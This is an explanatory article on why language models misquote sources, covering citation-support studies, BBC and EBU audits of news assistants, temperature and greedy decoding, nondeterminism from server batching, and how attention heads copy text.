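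In the veterinary study, people also checked whether the quotations supported the claims. The researchers kept only passages whose excerpts matched the source, exactly or with ellipses, and split them into 4,068 small claims. Three veterinary students or practitioners judged each claim against its excerpts, and they found almost half of the claims unsupported. The clinical study likewise found that real quotations often don't support the claims beside them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the clinical study judged whole sentences and the veterinary study judged parts of sentences.

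The veterinary experts were generally stricter than the language models that judged the same claims. Four of the weaker models marked only about 20% of the claims as unsupported. In the clinical study's hand-check, the human readers were slightly more lenient than the model. A model judge can therefore be more lenient or stricter than people, depending on the model and its instructions, and a support figure is hard to interpret unless people have checked that judge.

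### Earlier measurements in news answers

Before these studies, the best-known figures came from broadcasters testing consumer chatbots. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC normally blocks these chatbots from its website but lifted the blocks for the test. BBC journalists reviewed the answers, and the BBC published the results in February 2025.

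The journalists found eight quotations that the assistants had either altered or attributed to a BBC article that didn't contain them. Dividing these eight by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations gives 13%. The BBC, in its foreword, and the journalism site Nieman Lab both describe this figure as the share of quotations from BBC articles that were affected. Some answers may have contained several quotations, in which case the share was lower than 13%.

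One of the altered quotations came from a statement by the singer Liam Payne's family after his death. They remembered his "kind, funny and brave soul", which Perplexity changed to "kind, loving, and brave soul". The new word fits the tribute, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it. In an answer about shoplifting, Copilot credited the BBC with a phrase that seems to have come from a police force's website.

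The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four products gave in May and June 2025. Of these, 1,053 contained direct quotations. The journalists rated an answer as having a significant issue if its quotations could materially mislead a reader because the words were wrong or the answer named the wrong speaker.

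| Product | Answers with quotations | Significant issue with quotations | Minor issue with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% |

The EBU's overall 12% is close to the BBC's earlier 13%, but the BBC counted bad quotations, while the EBU counted answers with a serious problem. About 40% of the answers with quotations in the EBU study had at least a minor problem.

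Many of the examples fit the table of deviations in the previous section. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying "Our members cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". In the BBC article it cited, she said they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of that size. The reworded quotation keeps her meaning but is less blunt. The same answer included two quotations that the BBC's reviewer couldn't find anywhere. In another case, ChatGPT took a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" and attributed it to President Zelensky, although the cited article attributes it to the minister.

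These results don't show that quoting has improved since 2025, even though the best 2026 figures look far better. The news assistants had no instruction to quote exactly, and they found their own sources on the web. The published results don't show how much of each article the search tool put into the model's context, and an assistant that received only a headline and a few lines could not have copied the rest. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, both older than any model in the veterinary study. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

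### The temperature settings in these tests

None of these studies used a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues left every model at its provider's default temperature. Kartáč and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations of 1.0 for five of the models and 0.6 for Mistral Small 4. The broadcasters used consumer products with their default settings. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the program randomly picked another word when the source's exact next word had the top score.

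The repeated clinical runs don't show how many errors random sampling caused. Haiku 4.5's share of claims with an acceptable quotation stayed between 55.8% and 59.3%, but different quotations may have failed each time. Comparing models doesn't help either. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest temperature in the veterinary study and by far the worst record, but it differs from the other five models in much more than temperature. A fair test has to give one model the same text to copy at temperature zero, where random sampling can't cause errors.

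## Why are words changed or dropped even at temperature zero?

Temperature changes how a program chooses among the tokens a model has scored, but not which token has the top score. If the top-scoring token isn't the next one in the source, lowering the temperature makes the misquotation more likely, and at temperature zero the program writes the wrong token every time.

### What temperature does to the scores

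The program divides every logit by the temperature, T, before it turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

> p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum covers every token j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities, like those for "cat", "ball" and "car" in the first section. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the logits, so the leading token gains probability at the expense of the others. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead and take the top-scoring token at each step, as *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

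When only two tokens are plausible, the gap between their logits determines the probability of each at a given temperature. Suppose a model is copying "Those already taking it should stop over two weeks" from Guideline A and has just written "stop". The next word in the source is "over", and the only plausible alternative is "after". The table gives the probability that the model writes "after".

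| Temperature | If "after" leads by 0.4 | If "over" leads by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.005% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, the model scores the source's word higher, so random sampling almost never picks the wrong word at a temperature of 0.2. In the middle column, the model scores the wrong word higher. Sampling still picks the source's word 40% of the time at temperature 1, but never at zero. Lowering the temperature to zero therefore removes random errors but makes an error certain wherever the wrong word scores highest. Repeating the request doesn't help, apart from the small variations between identical runs that the next section covers.

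### How small risks add up

Random slips are still worth removing, because a quotation offers many chances to make one. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting 150 in a row right is 0.999^150, or about 86%, so about one quotation of that length in seven would contain an error. For 1,000 tokens, the chance drops to 37%. In the two-token case, 99.9% corresponds to a lead of about 6.9. Halving the temperature then cuts the risk per token from one in a thousand to about one in a million, which raises the chance of getting all 150 tokens right to more than 99.9%.

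How much a lower temperature helps depends on the model and the starting temperature. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. Temperature matters less at ordinary settings. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures from 0 to 1 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and temperature zero gave the most accurate answers in only 60% of them. With 32,000 tokens of context, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about two points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. These scores measure whether answers were right, not whether their wording matched the source.

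The 86% figure also assumes that every token has the same independent chance of being miscopied, but real copying errors don't follow that pattern. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked eleven openly available models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into Python code. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, copied lists of 100 numbers perfectly in every run, roughly 20,000 numbers in total. At that error rate it should have copied most lists of 300 as well, but it never completed one, and on average it included only 74% of the numbers.

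Errors cluster partly because each wrong token joins the context for everything after it. Haque and colleagues point out that this can send even greedy decoding off course. A model can also lose its place in the text, and a comparison with the original can then count that one slip as hundreds of separate mistakes. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini reproduce texts made of random words while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. A line-by-line comparison also marked many other words as damaged, but 74% of these came after the point where the answer had lost the structure of the original.

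Some of the unwanted changes were real, however. In answers that kept the right number of words on every line, when the model changed a word that no rule covered, 95% of the time it used a replacement word from one of the rules in its instruction.

### Copying tests without random draws

The most direct evidence on temperature zero comes from *When Copying Is Hard*, by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the clinical study. They ran their main experiments at temperature zero, with four tasks:

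- **Contract.** The instruction names several clauses in a contract from a US company filing. The model must return the full text of each one, including headings and line breaks, inside a JSON object (a common format for structured data).
- **Literature.** The model gets part of a biomedical paper and the opening words of a passage, and must copy the passage that contains a particular detail.
- **Code.** The model briefly explains a block of Python code, then quotes it from a given first line to the matching closing line.
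- **Random sequence.** The model copies a long, made-up encryption key.

The researchers scored answers by exact match, so one wrong character fails the whole answer. They ignored only blank lines, spaces at the start or end, and harmless spacing differences in code. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. The researchers ran the first three models themselves and used the other three through their developers' online services.

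| Model | Contract | Literature | Code | Random sequence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.67 | 68.28 | 54.15 | 53.60 | 45.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.31 | 77.24 | 80.35 | 67.20 | 60.28 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.15 | 41.38 | 96.07 | 42.80 | 49.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.33 | 80.00 | 65.50 | 81.20 | 65.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.84 | 80.00 | 90.83 | 78.40 | 72.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.03 | 77.24 | 97.38 | 99.20 | 82.46 |

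Zhang and colleagues call the last three models "frontier", but GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are small, cheap models from 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much more capable. It copied all but two of the 250 keys perfectly but failed on 44% of the contracts.

The researchers also reran Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.7 on the three tasks that use real documents, three times with each of two common methods of excluding very unlikely tokens. In every run, the number of exact answers on each task stayed within two of the temperature-zero result. Different answers may have failed in different runs, and excluding unlikely tokens prevents the most extreme errors. Still, temperature zero didn't score clearly better, as it should have if random draws had caused many of this model's failures.

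Rewording the instruction affected scores far more than temperature did. One paraphrase of the literature instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2% to 55.9%, while another left it almost unchanged. On code, one paraphrase lowered the score from 80.4% to 71.2% and the other raised it to 89.5%. Greedy decoding always picks the top-scoring token, but which token scores highest depends on the whole context, including the wording of the request.

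### The source margin

Zhang and colleagues use a quantity called the source margin to find where copying goes wrong. It compares the token that would continue the source with its strongest rival:

> source margin = (logit of the next source token) − (highest logit among all other tokens)

In the "over" and "after" example, the margin is −0.4 in the middle column of the table and +2 in the last. Greedy decoding picks the source's token when the margin is positive and a different token when it is negative, even if the margin is only −0.01.

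In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins over their closest rivals, while the errors were concentrated near zero. When the model changed a word in the middle of a passage, the source's token usually scored slightly below a rival. When the model ran past the end of the passage, the next source token often still scored slightly above its rivals at the point where the model should have stopped.

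Two failures that the researchers picked at random and traced token by token show how little it takes to cause a copying error. In one, the model was copying a key that contained "IPv" and wrote "Ipv", though it copied everything around it correctly. The margin fell just below zero at that one token, so greedy decoding chose the version with the lowercase "p".

In the other, the model had to extract a procedure for introducing genetic material into cells. It copied the first sentence, which ended with a supplier's name and location, and stopped. The next sentence was "Control cells were transfected with empty vector." The margin had turned negative at the word "Control."

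The second case explains how greedy decoding can drop text as well as change it. A model stops quoting by producing a token, such as a closing quotation mark or the special token that ends the response. If that token is more probable than any other, including the source's next word, the model leaves out the rest of the passage. The model can also skip text in the middle of a sentence, when a word from further along in the source is more probable than the next one.

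Models are most likely to stop copying in the wrong place when the text repeats itself. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature zero, and GPT-5.5 at its default temperature, on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly but often failed on long runs of a single letter. Given 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes returned far too many, sometimes too few and sometimes none. Across all lengths, it gave empty answers to 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and to none of the random ones.

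Guo and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In a run of identical letters, the last few letters are the same at every point, so a model that finds its place by matching recent text (the work of attention heads, which a later section describes) can't tell how far along the run it is. They also proved that in certain simplified models, once a run is long enough, adding another letter leaves the logits unchanged. If greedy decoding writes the letter once in that state, it will therefore write it forever. The proof doesn't cover the commercial models they tested, although the overruns look similar.

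### What happens when the margins are corrected

If errors come from source tokens that narrowly lose, then raising the right margins should prevent them. Zhang and colleagues built a tool called CopyGen to do this. It leaves the language model as it is and adds three small trained components, which work as follows:

1. When at least the last five tokens of the output match a stretch of the source, one component decides whether the model should be copying.
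2. If so, another component estimates how many more source tokens to copy.
3. The language model scores the proposed tokens in turn, and the last component raises or lowers each source margin.
4. The program writes out the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin isn't above zero.

Exact match rose from 51.9% to 70.3%, averaged over the three smaller models and all four tasks. The gains were largest for random sequences, from 54.5% to 88.4%, and for literature, from 62.3% to 86.4%. Contracts improved only from 13.7% to 23.6%. In the two traced failures, the correction raised the margins for "IPv" and "Control" back above zero, and the model copied both passages correctly.

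The correction accounts for nearly all of the gain. When the researchers removed it but kept the rest of CopyGen, average exact match fell back to 51.8%. Detecting that the model is copying and proposing the right words adds almost nothing if the original scores still determine the output.

They also tried two simple rules on Qwen3-8B in place of the trained correction. Doubling every margin raised the average for the three document tasks only from 58.0% to 58.1%. The temperature formula predicts this, since halving the temperature also doubles every margin, and doubling a negative margin leaves it negative. Adding 1 to every margin raised the average to only 59.5%, because a constant that corrects a word in the middle of a passage also makes the model more likely to continue past the end. The trained correction reached 72.9%. It can distinguish the two situations because it also uses the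 model's internal state, the long list of numbers from which the network computes its logits.

These results are good evidence that the failures came from the ranking of tokens and that a program can often repair the ranking without retraining the model. They don't explain why the wrong token scored higher. Not every repair was small. The correction can shift the margin between two tokens by up to 8, enough to change their odds by a factor of about 3,000.

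### How much of the failure is really copying?

The contract scores are the most striking in the study but the weakest evidence about copying. A copy counts as failed if the model picks the wrong clauses, omits a heading, changes a line break or gets the requested JSON wrong. The paper's example contract question asks for four clauses at once. If every question did so, and each clause had the same independent chance of success, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 56% would mean that it got about 87% of the individual clauses right.

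Fine-tuning the three smaller models, which means training them further on 658 examples of the task, raised their scores on contracts from 5.7% to 90.1% for Qwen3-4B, from 16.3% to 96.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.2% to 98.6% for Ministral-8B. The models could clearly reproduce legal text. Before fine-tuning, they probably failed mostly because they hadn't learned the conventions of the task, such as where a clause begins and ends and how to lay out the answer.

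Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score on the random keys, which involve almost nothing except copying, only from 53.6% to 56.0%. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned model then raised it to 90.4%. Training on examples and correcting the margins therefore fixed separate problems in this model. The separation was less clear in the two larger models, because fine-tuning alone brought them to at least 90% on the keys.

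Another experiment supports this. When the researchers trained CopyGen on code and contracts and tested it on literature, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5%, almost as high as with training on literature itself. When they trained it on literature and code and tested it on contracts, the score stayed at 16.3%, so what CopyGen had learned about copying from the other two didn't help with contracts.

The scoring also has problems. In the literature example printed in the paper, the source contains the reference number "[33]" but the expected answer omits it, so a perfect copy would fail. If many of the expected answers omit such numbers, this would help explain why four very different models all scored between 77% and 80% on literature. It would also mean that fine-tuning raised the scores partly by teaching models to leave the numbers out. In the printed contract example, by contrast, a stray document number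 interrupts a sentence and the expected answer keeps it. A model that removed the number would fail, which is harsh but correct for a test of verbatim copying.

The random keys are therefore the cleanest of the four tests, and models differ widely on them. At temperature zero, the small models failed on a third to more than half of the keys, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on fewer than one in a hundred. A strong model copying text that doesn't repeat itself almost always gets the characters right. Deciding which words to copy and where to stop is harder, and a lower temperature doesn't help with either.

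### Other settings that damage copying

Temperature is only one of the settings that control how a program picks tokens, and some of the others directly interfere with quotation. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) encountered several of these in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, where they fine-tuned three older models to reproduce essays, debates and web posts while inserting tags around each claim and piece of supporting evidence. They set the temperature to 0.01 and top-p to 0.1. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches the stated level, so at 0.1 the top token is usually the only candidate left. Together, the two settings amount to greedy decoding.

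The models still changed the text. "We will do what we do best" became "We will do what we did best", "the least restrictive environment" became "the less restrictive environment", and "the other students" became "the other children". A model also added "job" after "this" in "She's been doing this for 30 years".

On the essays, the fine-tuned GPT-2 preserved 99.77% of the text, OPT 99.11% and Llama 3 92.10%. Even at GPT-2's rate, only about 71% of 150-token passages would come through intact if errors fell evenly across all tokens. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster. Llama 3 substituted few words, and much of its shortfall came from malformed tags and other breakdowns. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't ask for verbatim text, but the researchers report that more strongly worded requests for it didn't end the changes.

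They traced some of the breakdowns to three settings:

- **A ban on repeated phrases** (no_repeat_ngram_size) sometimes sent the model into a loop. This setting forbids the program from writing any sequence of a chosen number of tokens twice. If the program counts the prompt as well as the answer, a ban on repeating four tokens makes it impossible to copy more than three in a row from a source in the prompt.
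- **A limit on output length** (max_new_tokens) cut some answers off before the end.
- **No cap on the number of candidate tokens** (top_k = 0) made word substitutions more likely, according to the researchers. This is hard to square with their other settings. At a temperature of 0.01, a token that leads by only 0.1 is already about 22,000 times as probable as its rival, so removing the cap should make almost no difference.

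A repetition penalty is milder than a ban on repeated phrases. Developers use it because greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such loops in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and applies a penalty of 1.25 to the raw logits to prevent them. In the usual version, the program takes each token that has already appeared and, if its logit is positive, divides the logit by the penalty. Suppose the source's next word, "over", has a logit of 10, and "after" has a logit of 9. The source margin is +1, so greedy decoding would copy correctly without a penalty. If the penalty covers the prompt, which contains the source, dividing by 1.25 lowers the logit of "over" to 8. If "after" hasn't appeared yet, its logit stays at 9, and greedy decoding picks it instead.

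This kind of penalty makes every word of the source less likely and favors synonyms that the source doesn't use, which is the opposite of what quoting requires. A user who asks for exact quotations at temperature zero may never find out that the penalty is on. But it can't be the whole explanation for failed copying, because Qwen3.5 still failed on repeated letters when Guo and colleagues set its penalty to 1, which turns it off.

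Output limits are easier to understand but can be hard to recognize afterward. In the number-copying test by Haque and colleagues, the two best models included at most 271 and 259 of the 500 numbers. Random errors would be unlikely to stop both at about the same point. The researchers suggest that the models either hit an output limit or tended to end long, repetitive answers early, but they couldn't tell which without the lengths of the raw outputs. A developer can raise a limit with a single setting, but that won't help if the model stops early because it gives the end token the top score.

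## Does temperature zero give the same output every time?

Temperature zero does not reliably give the same output every time, at least when a model runs on a shared server. The program always picks the top-scoring token, but the scores can vary slightly between identical requests, and this sometimes changes which token scores highest.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. If a model copying Guideline A scores "after" well above the correct word, "over", it could repeat the same misquotation in a hundred answers. Output can also vary without being wrong, as when a model quotes a different relevant sentence each time but copies each one exactly.

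Making a language model more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) trained a small model to widen the gap between its top-scoring token and the runner-up, whether or not the top token was right. The model then answered grade-school math questions, once on their own and once in groups of 32. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the extra training reduced the share of answers that differed between the two conditions from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers from 35.9% to 33.1%.

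### Why the scores vary

To calculate a logit, a program adds up long lists of numbers, rounding as it goes. With rounded numbers, the order of addition can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits of any number and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
- If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8. Adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

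Real computers keep more digits in most formats, but the effect is the same. Many language models run in a format called bfloat16, which keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. In that format, a logit between 8 and 16 has to be a multiple of 0.0625.

This explains how the total can change, but not why identical requests would add the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues against a common explanation, that the order varies because a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. The calculations that produce a model's logits normally include no step in which the cores' finishing order matters. When the AI company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit.

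The company traces the variation to the way servers group requests:

1. A server processes requests from several users together, as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. The software picks a fast way of adding numbers for a batch of that size. With a large batch, one core might add a list of 100 numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software might split the list into five groups of 20 and add the subtotals at the end.
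3. The new order changes the rounding, so the logits come out slightly different.
4. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the difference can put the other one first.
5. The program adds that token to the context, and the rest of the answer can take a different course.

Nothing from other users' requests leaks into the answer. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. But users can't see or control the other requests, so the output appears to them to vary for no reason.

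### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but if the model had been copying a biography that says "Queens, New York", the other eight would have been misquotations. Most of the variation came later, when the 992 answers split into dozens of versions.

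The company then replaced the parts of the software that add up numbers with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. Engineers call this property batch invariance. With the new software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the system slower. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company had made little effort to optimize the code.

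### How often a token flips

Measurements from 2026 show that batching changes few tokens, but enough to alter many answers. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave math and programming problems to five openly available models at temperature zero. They compared the output at several batch sizes with a repeatable reference run and counted only the tokens up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, depending on the model and the set of problems.

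Most changes replaced one highly ranked token with another. In four of the models, the token from the reference run was always among the top three candidates in the batched run. But in the fifth, a model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, about 12% of the changes involved a token from outside the top eight.

When Chu and colleagues corrected the flipped tokens, the rest of the answer matched the reference run. Two of the models needed only about one correction per answer, so a single near-tie can cause all the differences between two long answers.

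Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found an even closer link with near-ties. They compared a small model's predictions for the same text processed alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 predictions, 62 changed, and in all 62 the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all predictions were that close. When they processed the text alone twice, no predictions changed.

How often batching changes the output also depends heavily on the number format. On one type of GPU, it changed 320 of the 32,640 predictions in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit format. Running a model in 32 bits is therefore one way to get repeatable output, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

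A quick test can easily miss the effect of batch size. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of eight shifted the gap between the top two logits in about half of the model's predictions, but batches of 32 never shifted it. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes had any effect, so a developer who tested only that length would conclude that the system was repeatable.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that changing the number or type of GPUs alters the output, as changing the batch size does. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early step can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

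Good evidence is scarcer for commercial services, because outsiders can't see how the companies run them. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, or about five in 20 runs and seven in 30. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was different.

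The results for a second model make these figures less trustworthy. Nicholson ran a Llama model on a single GPU, one request at a time, so at temperature zero it should have given the same answer to a prompt every time, but it averaged two or three different answers per prompt. Something in the set-up other than batching must have varied, and the same thing may have affected the GPT-4o mini results.

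### Which systems offer repeatable output

People who run an openly available model on their own hardware can now get repeatable output by changing a setting. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has a batch-invariant mode that works on many recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Its developers have tested the mode on several dozen models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta and may slow the system down.

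Such a mode still needs testing. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version of vLLM's code on several small models, and each one's output still varied with the batch. They didn't test the model the developers had used, and vLLM has since changed its code.

Making output repeatable now slows models down less than it did at first. SGLang, a rival to vLLM, added a repeatable mode soon after the Thinking Machines Lab experiment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown at about 34%, compared with about 62% for the Thinking Machines Lab version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes batch-invariant software that the developers use for debugging and consistent training, with minimal overhead. *Detent* (2026) describes its serving system as batch-invariant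 at close to normal speed.

The slowdown can also affect people who don't need repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output cut throughput by 56% for the whole batch. Its system generates each token with the fast software, then checks it with a slower, repeatable calculation. Chu and colleagues reduced the slowdown further by checking only near-ties. For one Llama model, they checked about 19% of the tokens and still got fully repeatable answers in their tests.

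All these methods make an answer independent of the other requests in the batch, but the answer still depends on the model, the type of GPU and the software version. Someone who moves the same model to a new server may therefore get different text, even with the repeatable mode on.

### What users of commercial models can control

Users can't set the temperature to zero on several of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so it never accepts a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the setting out, and warns that some values will make the request fail.

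| Model | Can the user set a temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No; some values cause an error |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same restriction as Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The setting has no effect |

OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that OpenRouter ignores the temperature instead of rejecting the request. This behavior is the easiest to overlook, because a developer could set the temperature to zero, see no error and wrongly assume that the setting was working.

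When a model has no temperature setting, the provider decides how much randomness to allow. These models presumably still draw tokens at random, so their output varies because of sampling as well as rounding. OpenAI's guide also tells developers to remove the option that returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so developers can't see where another word was almost as likely as the one in the quotation.

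Some services let users set a seed, the starting number for the formula that generates a program's "random" draws. The same seed produces the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed removes the variation from sampling but not from rounding and batching. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so a seed makes no difference.

The providers' own descriptions of seeds are cautious:

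- OpenAI describes the output as "mostly deterministic" if the seed and all other settings stay the same. Each response includes a code, called a system fingerprint, that changes when OpenAI updates the model or the servers, which happens a few times a year.
- Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Longer responses generally vary more.
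- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, goes furthest. It tells users that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may end this.

A post in OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, points out that the company has marked the seed parameter as deprecated, which usually means it plans to remove the setting.

Changing to a new model can alter the output far more than rounding does, because the new model has different logits throughout. Users can't always avoid the change. OpenAI, for example, lists August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. A prompt that reliably produced exact quotations from that model might not work with its replacement.

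### When the same request quotes correctly only some of the time

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, many of Qwen3-8B's copying errors also occurred where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. A change in batch size can reverse the order of two such tokens.

Suppose a model is copying Guideline A and has just written "stop". The logit of "over" is 12.5625 and the logit of "after" is 12.5, the smallest gap that bfloat16 allows at that size. The program writes "over", and the quotation is exact. A minute later, the user sends the same request while the server is busier, the logits round differently, and the two values swap. The program now writes "stop after two weeks".

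The flip rates from math and programming don't show how often flips occur in quotations. Copied words usually have a larger lead than words the model composes, so flips should be rarer within a quotation. The choices around the quotation may be less stable. One changed word in the claim, or in the hidden reasoning before it, can lead the model to quote a different sentence, stop at a different point or leave out the citation.

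It can therefore be worth repeating a request after a misquotation, but only if the source's token lost narrowly.

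## How does a model copy text, and why can it keep the meaning but lose the words?

A language model copies text with components called attention heads. Experiments on small models have found two kinds that matter for quotation. Token heads find the next token of the source and raise its logit. Concept heads retrieve the meaning of the next word or name, which the model can express in several ways. If the token heads contribute too little, or find the wrong place in the source, the model can still write a fluent sentence that keeps the source's meaning but changes its wording.

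### How attention finds the next token

As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list layer by layer. An attention head updates the current token's list with information from earlier tokens. It scores each earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the tokens' information in proportion to those weights. Each layer has many heads, and Llama-2-7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 in total.

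An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier place where the current text occurred and promotes the token that came next. Suppose a model is quoting the second sentence of Guideline A and has written "Those already taking it should stop". The copying then works like this:

1. When the model first processed the guideline, a head in an early layer added to each token a record of the token before it. The guideline's "over" therefore carries the information that it follows "stop".
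2. The model has just written "stop", so an induction head in a later layer gives most weight to earlier tokens that follow "stop". In this source, that means "over".
3. The head passes on the identity of that token, which raises the logit of "over".
4. The program writes "over", and the same process finds "two", then "weeks".

This works only if the matched words occur in only one place. "Should" occurs twice in Guideline A, once before "not" and once before "stop". After "Those already taking it should", a head that compared only the last word would find both continuations. If it promoted "not", the model could produce "Those already taking it should not receive the drug", the spliced quotation from the table of deviations. Comparing two words avoids this, because "it should" occurs only once in the guideline. In most prose, a few words are enough to identify a place. The same is true of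 random strings, as Guo and colleagues point out, which helps explain why models copy those so well.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Matching one token at a time doesn't easily explain how models translate, because equivalent phrases such as the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" can split into different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that copy whole words by meaning. They tested four openly available models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

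Their method can be illustrated with "waxwing", the name of a bird, which splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. They wrote a prompt containing a series of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". A model that copies will continue with "ax".
2. They made a second version in which different random tokens replaced everything before the repeat, so there was no "waxwing" to copy.
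3. They recorded one head's output in the first version, at the token just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same point in the second.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

The inserted output comes from a point before the "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely is affecting a token two steps ahead and is probably copying the whole word. The researchers scored every head this way on 1,024 names and terms. To find token heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

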